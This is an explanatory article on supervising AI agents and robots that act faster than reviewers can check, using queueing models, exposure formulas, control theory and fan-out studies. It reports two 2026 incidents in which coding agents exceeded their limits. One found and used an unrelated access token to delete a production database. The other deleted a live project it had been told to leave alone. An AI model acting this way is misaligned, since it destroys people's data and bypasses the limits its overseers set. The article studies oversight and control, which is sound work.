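# Supervising agents that act faster than their supervisor can review

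## What does it mean to supervise agents that act faster than you can check?

Supervising faster agents means staying responsible for work that they do more quickly than you can check it. The supervisor, who may be a person or an AI model, answers for the work and can limit, correct or stop it. The subordinate agents are programs, robots or models that act on delegated authority, usually faster than the supervisor and at a lower cost per action. When the supervisor is a person, the job is usually called human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

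"Fast" means something different in each field where this problem arises. A robot swarm is a large group of fairly simple robots that coordinate mostly by reacting to their neighbours. Each robot changes course within seconds, without waiting for an operator who has dozens of others to watch. Automated trading programs send and cancel orders on an exchange by rules their owners wrote in advance. The quickest react in microseconds (millionths of a second), so no person can judge an order before it reaches the market. A language-model orchestrator splits a task among several copies of a model, which each run commands and edit files. A person could follow a single command, which may take seconds, but many of these "tool calls" run in parallel.

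### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, also requires a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. Each pass through the loop can change something in the world, and the next can begin without human input.

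An orchestrator is a language model that divides a task and hands the parts to model instances called subagents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which the orchestrator creates each subagent during the work and chooses its role, underlying model, tools and local context (the text that the subagent starts from). A person supervising the orchestrator therefore cannot inspect the whole team before the work starts. The person can, however, fix the budget in advance, which under the same definition may cap the steps, the number of agents, the time or the money.

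People build such systems because a small amount of judgement from an expensive model seems to improve the results of cheaper ones considerably. Gao and colleagues tested this on eight kinds of task. They barred the orchestrator from using tools or answering by itself, so it had to work through a pool of cheaper models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as orchestrator, the average score was 50.5, against 24.4 for the best of the cheap models working alone. With a small model, Qwen3-30b-a3b, in the same role, the score was only 25.2, so delegation added almost nothing without a capable orchestrator. Because the comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 working alone, it shows that a strong model can improve the results of cheap ones, but not how much the cheap ones add to the strong one.

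The other attraction is speed. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes sessions in which its coding agent runs tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. In the company's main example, the programmer Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another, producing roughly 750,000 lines of new code in eleven days. A reviewer would have had to read about 68,000 lines a day to keep up. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the new version was not yet in production, so it is better evidence of volume than of quality. Anthropic also warns that such workflows use substantially more tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, than an ordinary session, so the total may not be cheap even if each subagent is.

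Ordinary use of a coding agent already follows this pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

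A software team might have one human reviewer, one orchestrator and 20 coding subagents. The reviewer sets a task, such as replacing an outdated component throughout a large program. The orchestrator divides it into parts, and the subagents edit files and run tests. Twenty is realistic because Anthropic's documentation gives it as the default cap on subagents running at once in a Claude Code session. By default, these subagents start in the background. Each works in its own context, can run on a faster and cheaper model, and returns a summary to the orchestrator. The documentation gives no limit on the total per session, and subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation.

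The orchestrator in this team is both a supervisor and a subordinate. It is responsible for 20 workers, whose individual steps it mostly does not see, and it answers to the reviewer for the result. The programmer Simon Willison describes a simpler arrangement in which the parent agent pauses while a single subagent runs. Pausing keeps the parent from building on a mistake, but the parent cannot catch the mistake while it is paused.

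### Lateness and lack of capacity

The reviewer in this team can fail by being late or by lacking capacity, and people often confuse the two. Even a good review is late if it comes after the action. The reviewer lacks capacity when there are more actions than they can review.

A supervisor can be too slow even when there is only one agent to review. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. Even a reviewer with nothing else to do would have had to notice the command, understand it and stop it within nine seconds.

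Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, described this failure decades earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he argued that "the very slowness of our human actions" may nullify our control of machines. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A bottle factory is slow by the standards of computing, but control depends on how the reaction time, the time from a harmful action until a correction or stop takes effect, compares with how quickly the harm builds up. Wiener also pointed out that a working off switch is not enough. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position.

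Lack of capacity has a simple formal statement in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). Let $V$ be the number of outputs that need review in some period, $L$ the time that one proper review takes, and $C$ the reviewer time available in that period. Real review is possible only if

$$V \times L \le C.$$

Review capacity, the number of actions a supervisor can properly check in the period, is then $C / L$. A busy week can break the inequality without lasting damage. The paper names three conditions that make the shortage permanent: people remain accountable for errors and so cannot hand the duty of review to the machine, reviewer time grows more slowly than AI-assisted output, and nothing ties the volume of submissions to review capacity. A publisher or a court cannot easily change the third condition, since anyone may submit, but the supervisor of a team of subagents can, at least in principle, by starting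 fewer of them.

Late review and limited review capacity need different remedies. An approval gate makes an action wait until someone or something permits it. This prevents late review, since nothing happens before the review, but it does not increase how much the reviewer can check. The 20 subagents now wait in a queue, or the reviewer begins to approve actions without reading them. Hiring more reviewers means more of the work gets read, but each reviewer still reads about the deletion after it has happened.

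In practice the two shortages worsen each other, because a reviewer with a backlog reaches every action later. Reid and colleagues nevertheless treat them as separate problems. They warn that a failure can cascade through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, and they also list "oversight saturation", a breakdown in which the volume of activity makes human scrutiny superficial. They note that saturation can persist for a long time before any particular failure slips through. The damage makes a late stop noticeable, but saturation may go unnoticed while the reviewer keeps approving work that happens to be fine.

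### Work that is too difficult to judge

Both shortages differ from a problem that AI safety researchers discuss far more often, which is how to supervise a system whose work the supervisor cannot evaluate at all. That problem is usually called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted from managing scarce human attention to managing insufficient human ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions. Amodei and colleagues defined the task in 2016 as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

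Much of the research has followed the later definition. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of the task itself. This helps a judge who could not have assessed the task directly, but it does less for a reviewer who could have assessed it and has 400 others to review. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) mentions together agents that act faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise, but these problems call for different tools. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on how people could keep up with the quantity of code and experiments that automated research produces. People in robotics and finance have dealt with this difficulty for longer, under other names.

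The software team example assumes that the reviewer could judge every edit correctly if given time. Wiener saw that this ability does not guarantee control, because machines can outrun people at a task without exceeding their intelligence in any way. Speed and difficulty are not entirely separate problems, since harder work takes longer to review, which raises $L$ and lowers capacity, but a test can still distinguish them. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the stream of work and measuring how many the reviewers catch under the normal load. If a reviewer misses a planted error at full load but finds it when given a free afternoon, the problem was lack of time. If the extra time does not help, the work is too difficult for that reviewer, and slowing the agents down will not fix it.

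### Before, during and after an action

A supervisor can act on a subordinate's action at three moments. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when people stop inspecting every step, the work of checking moves to other points in the process.

The supervisor can set limits before the agent acts. A delegation bound is any limit fixed in advance on a subordinate's scope, budget, lifetime, number of copies or power to delegate further. A rate limit caps how many actions the subordinate may take in a given time. Approval gates are also set in advance. A bound enforced by software works no matter how slow the supervisor is, so it is attractive when the supervisor can't keep up with the agent. Its weakness is that the supervisor must anticipate what to limit. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions,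 so nobody can list every sequence of actions and failures beforehand.

During the work, the supervisor watches and interrupts. A kill switch immediately stops an agent or a group of agents and cancels their pending actions. Where a person would be too slow, the intervention can be automated. A circuit breaker halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and an automatic checker, which is a rule or another model, evaluates individual actions at machine speed. A checkpoint is a planned point at which the work pauses for review or the system saves a state that it can later restore. The effectiveness of these controls depends on exposure, the most harm that can accumulate during the reaction time.

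After an agent has acted, its supervisor can only audit and repair. The supervisor reads the record, works out what went wrong, and corrects it, if possible by rollback, which restores the state from before the action.

People who use coding agents a lot tend to shift from the first of these moments towards the second. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent between human messages). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to active monitoring, which is plausible. But people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, or to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing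 too much. Interruptions made to steer the agent are little evidence of whether people would step in fast enough to prevent harm. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so in half of all turns people had less time than that to interrupt.

Public descriptions of agent systems cover monitoring much better than stopping or recovery. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, technical documents and governance texts. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in six, and recovery in two. They chose the sample for its detail and looked only at public material, so companies may well have recovery mechanisms they do not describe, but that does not help a customer who has to rely on the descriptions.

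### Reversible and irreversible actions

Whether a late review is useful depends mostly on whether the action can be undone. If a subagent makes a bad edit in a branch of the code that nobody else uses, a reviewer who finds it the next morning has lost only a night's work, but if the subagent has emailed a customer, the reviewer can only apologise. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a rollback that restores a code repository while a message sent along the way stays public. A supervisor therefore has to review irreversible actions before the agent takes them. As Shi and DiFranzo put it, a confirmation that appears after a payment has gone through comes too late to count as consent.

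On the law, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, both traditional oversight tools, may be ineffective for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances and can change over time. Deleting a file is reversible as long as a copy survives. A careless change to a shared component is easy to undo in the first minute but much harder an hour later, when 19 other subagents have built on it. Some effects can't be undone by a rollback at all, such as an agent's disclosure of confidential data to an outsider.

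In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified each call in isolation, so the figure misses sequences of harmless-looking steps that together cannot be undone. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, so the share may be higher in other kinds of work.

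If the figure is even roughly right, a thousand tool calls would contain about eight irreversible ones, and a reviewer who has no chance of reading a thousand can read eight with care. Reid and colleagues recommend a division of this sort, with automated policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for those that are irreversible or high in impact. This requires a filter that works at the agents' speed and identifies the irreversible actions before they take effect. If the filter mistakes a reversible action for an irreversible one, a subagent waits for a few minutes. The opposite mistake is worse, because the action goes through and the reviewer learns of it too late to do anything.

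## At what speed does a slower supervisor lose control?

A supervisor who tries to read every action loses control as soon as actions arrive faster than they can read them. If the supervisor only wants to keep the damage small, they can cope with much faster agents, as long as little harm builds up before a stop takes effect. If mistakes compound, control depends on how fast they grow compared with how often someone corrects them.

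The software team with one reviewer and 20 subagents is the example throughout. Suppose each subagent takes 30 actions a minute, so the team takes 600. The reviewer reads 12 a minute, or one every five seconds, and needs 90 seconds to react to a problem. These numbers are illustrative. Five seconds per action is optimistic for the reviewer, and one action every two seconds is fast for a subagent. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, puts a single call to a strong model at tens of seconds. Even at one action every 20 seconds per subagent, the team would take 60 a minute, five times what the reviewer can read.

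### Queues

With steady rates the calculation is simple bookkeeping. *AI Space Physics* (2026) writes the backlog $B$ as

$$B_{t+1} = \max(0,\; B_t + A_t - R),$$

where $A_t$ is the number of new items that need review in step $t$ and $R$ is the number the reviewer can handle in that step. In the example the backlog grows by 588 a minute and reaches 35,280 after an hour. By then the reviewer has read 720 actions, or 2 percent of the total. If they read in order, they have covered only the team's first 72 seconds of work. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, gives the average delay as the backlog divided by the throughput. At 12 a minute, the reviewer would need 49 hours to clear the queue even if the agents stopped at once.

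*Flow-by-Flow* shows that if the total load over any period exceeds capacity by no more than a fixed amount, the backlog never exceeds its starting size plus that amount. If the average load exceeds capacity, the backlog grows without limit.

Staying below capacity on average is still not enough when actions arrive irregularly. The simplest random queue has one reviewer, actions that arrive independently at an average rate $\lambda$, and review times that vary exponentially around an average of $1/\mu$. Both averages stay constant. With $\rho = \lambda/\mu$, the chance of finding $n$ actions waiting or under review is $(1-\rho)\rho^n$, so the mean number is $\rho/(1-\rho)$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the mean time from arrival to the end of the review:

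$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

For a reviewer who can read 12 actions a minute, the delays are as follows.

| Actions arriving per minute | Share of capacity | Mean delay | Reviews that take over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 seconds | 0.2% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 seconds | 5% |
| 10.8 | 90% | 50 seconds | 30% |
| 11.4 | 95% | 100 seconds | 55% |
| 11.88 | 99% | 500 seconds | 89% |

The delay matters because someone can undo an action without the cost growing only for a limited time, which Besanson calls the reversibility window. A review that arrives after the window closes is too late, even if the queue is stable. With a one-minute window, the mean delay stays within the window up to 11 actions a minute, but at that rate 37 percent of reviews come too late. To keep late reviews to 1 percent, the reviewer can accept only about 7.4 actions a minute, or 62 percent of nominal capacity.

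Besanson's rule is to deny an action if no reviewer answers in time. In his example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more is denied if no manager answers within 600 seconds.

This changes the result for a reviewer who reads only the irreversible actions. If 0.8 percent of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, this team would produce 4.8 of them a minute. At five seconds per review, the mean delay is a comfortable eight seconds or so, but the queue becomes unstable once a review takes 12.5 seconds. Irreversible actions probably deserve longer than that, so even a perfect filter would leave this reviewer overloaded unless the team worked more slowly.

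Real teams are likely to have longer delays than the formula predicts. Subagents that start together may finish together, and these bursts lengthen the wait for review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI assistance reduces the human time per task but increases the average wait, because errors the reviewer misses return as rework. In the example, the mean delay is 30 seconds when ten new actions a minute reach the reviewer. If 15 percent of reviewed actions return for another review, the mean total delay rises to five minutes.

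The review rate also isn't constant, because people tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up, and finds that sending the reviewer every action is less safe than sending only some. The result comes from a model rather than a trial with human reviewers, but it suggests that plans shouldn't assume 12 reviews a minute for a whole day.

Reid and colleagues propose that the system slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when load exceeds capacity. Adding reviewers is hardly practical in the example, because reading everything would take more than 50 people.

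### Exposure

A supervisor who cannot read everything may still be able to limit the harm. If harmful actions occur at a rate $r$, each does harm $h$, and the reaction time is $T$, the exposure is

$$E = r \times h \times T, \qquad T = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}}.$$

At 600 actions a minute and a reaction time of 90 seconds, the team takes 900 actions before a stop takes effect. This is the worst case, in which all 20 subagents have gone wrong. A single faulty subagent takes 45 actions in that time. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant during the reaction time and that the total harm is the sum of the separate harms. Solving it for $r$ gives a rate limit.

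Splitting the reaction time into stages shows which improvement would help most. Suppose an agent takes 10 actions per second, and its reviewer takes 60 seconds to notice a problem and 20 to decide what to do. The stop order then takes 10 seconds to work. Halving the time the stop order takes prevents 50 actions, while halving the time to notice prevents 300.

Noticing within 60 seconds is also optimistic for a reviewer who reads actions in order, because after an hour they are looking at actions nearly 59 minutes old. They would do better to sample the team's current actions instead. One faulty subagent produces a twentieth of the actions, so a reviewer who reads 12 random ones a minute would see one of its actions every 100 seconds on average. Sampling is much less effective at catching an isolated mistake, which the reviewer would miss 98 times out of 100.

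Exposure is also limited by what the agent can reach. If one action can destroy all of it, the rate of actions hardly matters, and neither does the supervisor's reaction time if it is longer than the action itself. Two incidents from 2026 came close to this extreme.

### The PocketOS database

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to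 manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database and its backups appeared to be gone.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

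*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, reports that the company restored all of the data and that it keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up their own. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation of 27 April. For about three days, PocketOS treated a reversible deletion as irreversible because it did not know about the surviving copy.

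The rescue also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. Another customer, who had dropped data from inside a running database, asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway's support staff replied that the cases were very different, because the snapshot that saved PocketOS protects against deleting a whole volume.

Crane and Railway disagree about several points:

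- Crane writes that Railway's tokens all give full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.
- Crane writes that the backups disappeared with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, they only looked unavailable in the user interface.
- Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that people online mostly blamed him.

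It is also not quite clear how far Railway has fixed the problem. Abdelwahab writes that deletions through the API now take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions from the dashboard already did. But in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, support staff told Subham that deletions from the command line or the API are immediate and permanent. That reply may predate the change.

### The 48,000 files

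In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* brought the post to wider attention. The developer had asked the agent to test repairs on a copy of the project and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had finished ten of its eleven tasks without trouble, so the developer had no warning from its earlier work that day.

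*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent's last task, rebuilding the test copy, went wrong. The existing script could not refresh the copy, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old copy. The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

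That is an average of about 540 deletions a second. A supervisor who reacted 90 seconds after the first deletion would have stopped the script 13 seconds before the end and saved roughly an eighth of the files. A log of tool calls could show all of these deletions as a single action, the launch of a script. A supervisor who estimates exposure from the number of tool calls can therefore be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

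Much less seems to have been recoverable here than at PocketOS. The developer had no current remote copy, and the script had damaged the folder where Git, a version-control program, keeps a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. Reddit users suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, though SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

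The evidence is also weaker than in the PocketOS case, where Railway confirmed the command and the deletion, although the nine-second figure comes from Crane. Every account here goes back to one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The figure of 48,218 is the developer's own reading of the log. Commenters mostly blamed the developer for working without a remote backup.

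A limit on tool calls per minute would not have prevented either loss, since a single command or script did the damage each time. The outcomes differed mainly because Railway held a copy that the agent could not reach.

### Errors that multiply

The exposure formula adds up separate harms, but a mistake in shared work can spread, as when other subagents build on a careless change to a shared component. Suppose the error multiplies by $a$ at each step and the supervisor corrects it every $k$ steps. Between corrections it grows by a factor of $a^k$. If each correction leaves a fraction $c$ of the error behind, the error shrinks over time only if

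$$c \times a^k < 1.$$

If a subagent takes 30 actions a minute and its error grows by 2 percent with each action, the error grows by a factor of 2.4 in 90 seconds and about 380 in ten minutes. A reviewer who removes nine-tenths of the error at each visit has to return within 116 actions, or just under four minutes, to stop the error from growing over successive visits. If the error grows by only 1 percent per action, the reviewer has almost eight minutes.

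The calculation assumes constant growth, corrections that take effect at once, and no upper limit on the damage. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a software project. Automated tests remove some errors as they appear, which lowers $a$. If $a$ falls below 1, the errors die out without the supervisor. Growth also slows once a mistake has spread to everything that depends on it. To estimate $a$, a team would have to trace how many later edits rely on a faulty one.

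### The data-rate theorem

Frequent corrections still fail if they contain too little information about the error. The data-rate theorem from control theory gives the minimum for a linear system, one in which the next error is a fixed multiple of the present error plus the correction and any disturbance. If the error multiplies by $a > 1$ at each step, the channel that carries the feedback must convey

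$$R > \log_2 a \quad \text{bits per step}.$$

A counting argument explains why. Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in an interval of width $w$. If the error grows by a factor of $a$ at each step, the interval has width $aw$ one step later. A message of $R$ bits can pick out one of $2^R$ equal parts, which leaves an interval of width $aw/2^R$. This is narrower than the original only if $2^R > a$, or equivalently $R > \log_2 a$. If several errors grow independently, $R$ must exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their growth factors.

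Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, asked how low the feedback data rate can go before no method of coding or control can stabilise a system with random disturbances. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter derived the same kind of bound around the same time. *Task-oriented Communication Design in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) explains in its history of the theorem that the necessary rate does not depend on how the messages are encoded.

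For the error that grows by 2 percent per action, corrections must carry at least 0.029 bits per action. A correction every 300 actions would therefore need at least 8.6 bits, enough to distinguish about 380 cases. An approval or rejection without a comment carries at most one bit, which is enough for only 35 actions, or 70 seconds of one subagent's work. A written comment can easily carry more than 8.6 bits, so a human reviewer is probably limited by the time it takes to find out what is wrong, not by the capacity to report it.

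These figures are an analogy, because the theorem does not apply directly to language-model agents. A software project has no single error that grows by a known constant. Even for nonlinear physical systems, Nair, Evans and colleagues had to assume in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems* that the system is deterministic, smooth, fully observed and controllable. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) does not derive a threshold from the local growth of errors, because its system is nonlinear and disturbances in it largely die out.

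Research on language models has only begun to use the theorem. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) reports that none of the work it surveyed on model memory or context compression made the connection to it. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) gives the conditions for stability when a channel's capacity changes over time. This extension looks promising for human review because a reviewer's capacity also changes. For now, anyone who wants a threshold for a team of agents would have to find it by experiment, reducing the feedback until the work deteriorates.

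### Ashby's law

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated a more general limit in 1956, the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the logarithm of the number of states that one can tell apart. In the version given by *The Law of Requisite Variety*,

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K,$$

where $D$ stands for the disturbances, $R$ for the regulator's possible responses and $E$ for the outcomes that remain. $K$ is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. If subagents can fail in 64 ways (6 bits), the reviewer has four responses (2 bits) and nothing buffers the failures, at least 16 different outcomes remain (4 bits).

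The bound assumes that a single response does not work equally well against many disturbances. A stop order often does work equally well against many of them, so a kill switch can be valuable even though it offers only one choice.

In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby linked his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies that link to language-model agents: if suppressing the disturbances takes more information than the channel can carry, a better policy or more authority will not help.

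*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that a supervisor may have a suitable response to every disturbance and still lack "temporal variety" if the response comes too slowly. The paper also distinguishes what a system could do from what it will do. The reviewer reading 59-minute-old actions has a stop button and a rollback command, but these add little to the range of responses the reviewer will actually make in time.

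Most applications of the law to AI agents are qualitative, because nobody can list all the ways an agent may go wrong. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a single audit cannot be the only oversight of a fleet of agents whose behaviour keeps changing, but states that this argument is not an information-theoretic proof.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to a test. It uses language models to judge whether a piece of work meets the constraints in an instruction. The paper's measure of the correction loop was −0.120 when the judge saw none of the constraints, +0.042 when it saw 63 percent of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all, so nearly all the gain came from the first 63 percent. The experiment also varied the form of the judge's report, from a single score to free text to more structured lists. The reports' accuracy predicted how the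 results ranked, but the number of bits they carried did not. If that holds for human supervisors too, a reviewer with five seconds per action would gain more from a short accurate report than from a long one.

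## How many robots can one person supervise?

One person can supervise about as many robots as they can return to before any of them starts to perform badly. If each robot needs individual attention, that number is usually small. A person can direct a hundred or more by giving orders to the whole group, but then they no longer check what each robot does.

### Neglect time and fan-out

A robot that gets no attention usually becomes less effective after a while, for example because it reaches an obstacle or finishes its last instruction. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define the neglect time, $NT$, as how long a neglected robot stays above a minimum acceptable level of effectiveness. The interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator needs to get the robot working well again. Entering the command takes only a small part of that time, because the operator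 first has to choose a robot, work out its situation and plan what it should do. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that working out the situation limits the number of robots one person can supervise more than anything else.

Each robot takes up $IT$ seconds of the operator's time in every cycle of $NT + IT$ seconds. The number of robots that fit into one cycle is the fan-out:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

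*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains why the formula adds one. The ratio counts the other robots the operator can help while the first robot runs alone, and the added one accounts for the first robot.

Suppose a robot works acceptably for eight minutes and then needs 80 seconds of attention. The fan-out is $480/80 + 1 = 7$. By the time the operator has helped the other six robots, 480 seconds have passed and the first one needs help again. With an eighth robot, every robot would wait 80 seconds in each round. The same arithmetic applies to the software team. If a subagent can work for ten minutes before it needs a two-minute review, one reviewer can handle six. To handle all 20, the reviewer would need each subagent to work for 38 minutes between reviews.

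The fan-out depends on how good the work has to be, since a lower standard means a longer neglect time, and on how much the robot can do by itself. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes with a joystick, an instruction for the next junction, or a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, the robots with waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of capacity, while the others were at or near zero. In a later trial with a real robot in a condemned building, performance again held up better under neglect with waypoints, but it peaked higher with junction instructions. The robot could not locate itself precisely, so waypoints on the map did not always match the right places in the building.

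Faster robots lower the fan-out because they reach their next obstacle sooner. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, had groups of eight people race to search simulated mazes. They gave each person more robots than they could use and counted how many were moving on average. With simple robots that stopped at any obstacle, the average fell from 2.54 at the lowest speed to 0.89 at three times that speed, which means people could not keep even one of the fastest robots moving all the time.

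Multiplying the speed by the number of moving robots gives a rough measure of the ground they covered. While the operator was the bottleneck, tripling the speed of the simple robots raised this measure only from 7.6 to 8.0. Robots that could bounce off obstacles and carry on did better, but a fivefold increase in speed still less than doubled their total. Making the robots more capable helped much more. At the original speed and with the same density of obstacles, the average number moving was 1.46 for the simple robots and 5.11 for robots that planned a route around nearby obstacles.

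The formula assumes the robots are independent, so that none can do another's job. To test it, Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with one group of people, then used them to predict how quickly another group would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, operators of the less autonomous robots finished sooner than predicted. They had placed the robots in different regions and ignored any robot that had no target nearby.

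### Waiting for the operator

The formula also assumes an operator who notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a robot spends waiting, either in a queue while the operator helps another robot or because the operator has not noticed the problem. If these waits add up to $WT$, the fan-out becomes

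$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

In an experiment that measured these waits, 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on strike missions. On average, an interaction took 81.5 seconds, a wait in the queue lasted 35 seconds, and an aircraft waited 264 seconds when the operator overlooked a problem. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the delays would differ on real missions, but they show how much the fan-out can fall. The following results are for a robot with a neglect time of eight minutes and an interaction time of 80 seconds.

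| Waits included | Time per problem | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 seconds | 7.0 |
| 35 seconds in the queue | 115 seconds | 5.2 |
| Queue, and one problem in four overlooked for 264 seconds | 181 seconds | 3.7 |
| Queue, and every problem overlooked for 264 seconds | 379 seconds | 2.3 |

When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the number of aircraft predicted from their data fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that helped the operator. They describe the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many aircraft someone could control. They also cite research in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At that load, the operator in the example could supervise about five robots, even without waits.

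Overlooked problems accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. A problem counted as overlooked only while the operator was doing nothing else. Most of the waiting therefore happened when the operator had time to act but didn't know that an aircraft needed help.

Even in the most automated version, where the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, the predicted number of aircraft still fell by 36 percent. Another version warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak, but the warning tool is a plausible example of how an aid can distract people from the work it is meant to help with.

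### One order for the whole group

An operator can get around the fan-out limit by commanding a swarm as a group instead of commanding each robot. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, $n$. If every robot works separately, the effort is proportional to $n$, or $O(n)$. If the robots have to work together but cannot coordinate by themselves, as when an operator steers several robots that are pushing one box, the effort grows faster than $n$. If they can coordinate by themselves, the operator can draw a region on a map and leave them to search it without colliding. This takes one order regardless of $n$, so the effort is constant, or $O(1)$.

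This works only while the operator can treat the swarm as a single unit. If the operator splits it into $k$ groups with separate tasks, the effort grows at least in proportion to $k$, and faster if the groups get in each other's way. The fan-out limit then applies to groups. Kolling and colleagues expect that complex missions will usually require such splits. *A review of human swarm interaction* lists the remote control of "swarms of swarms" among the subjects that still need research.

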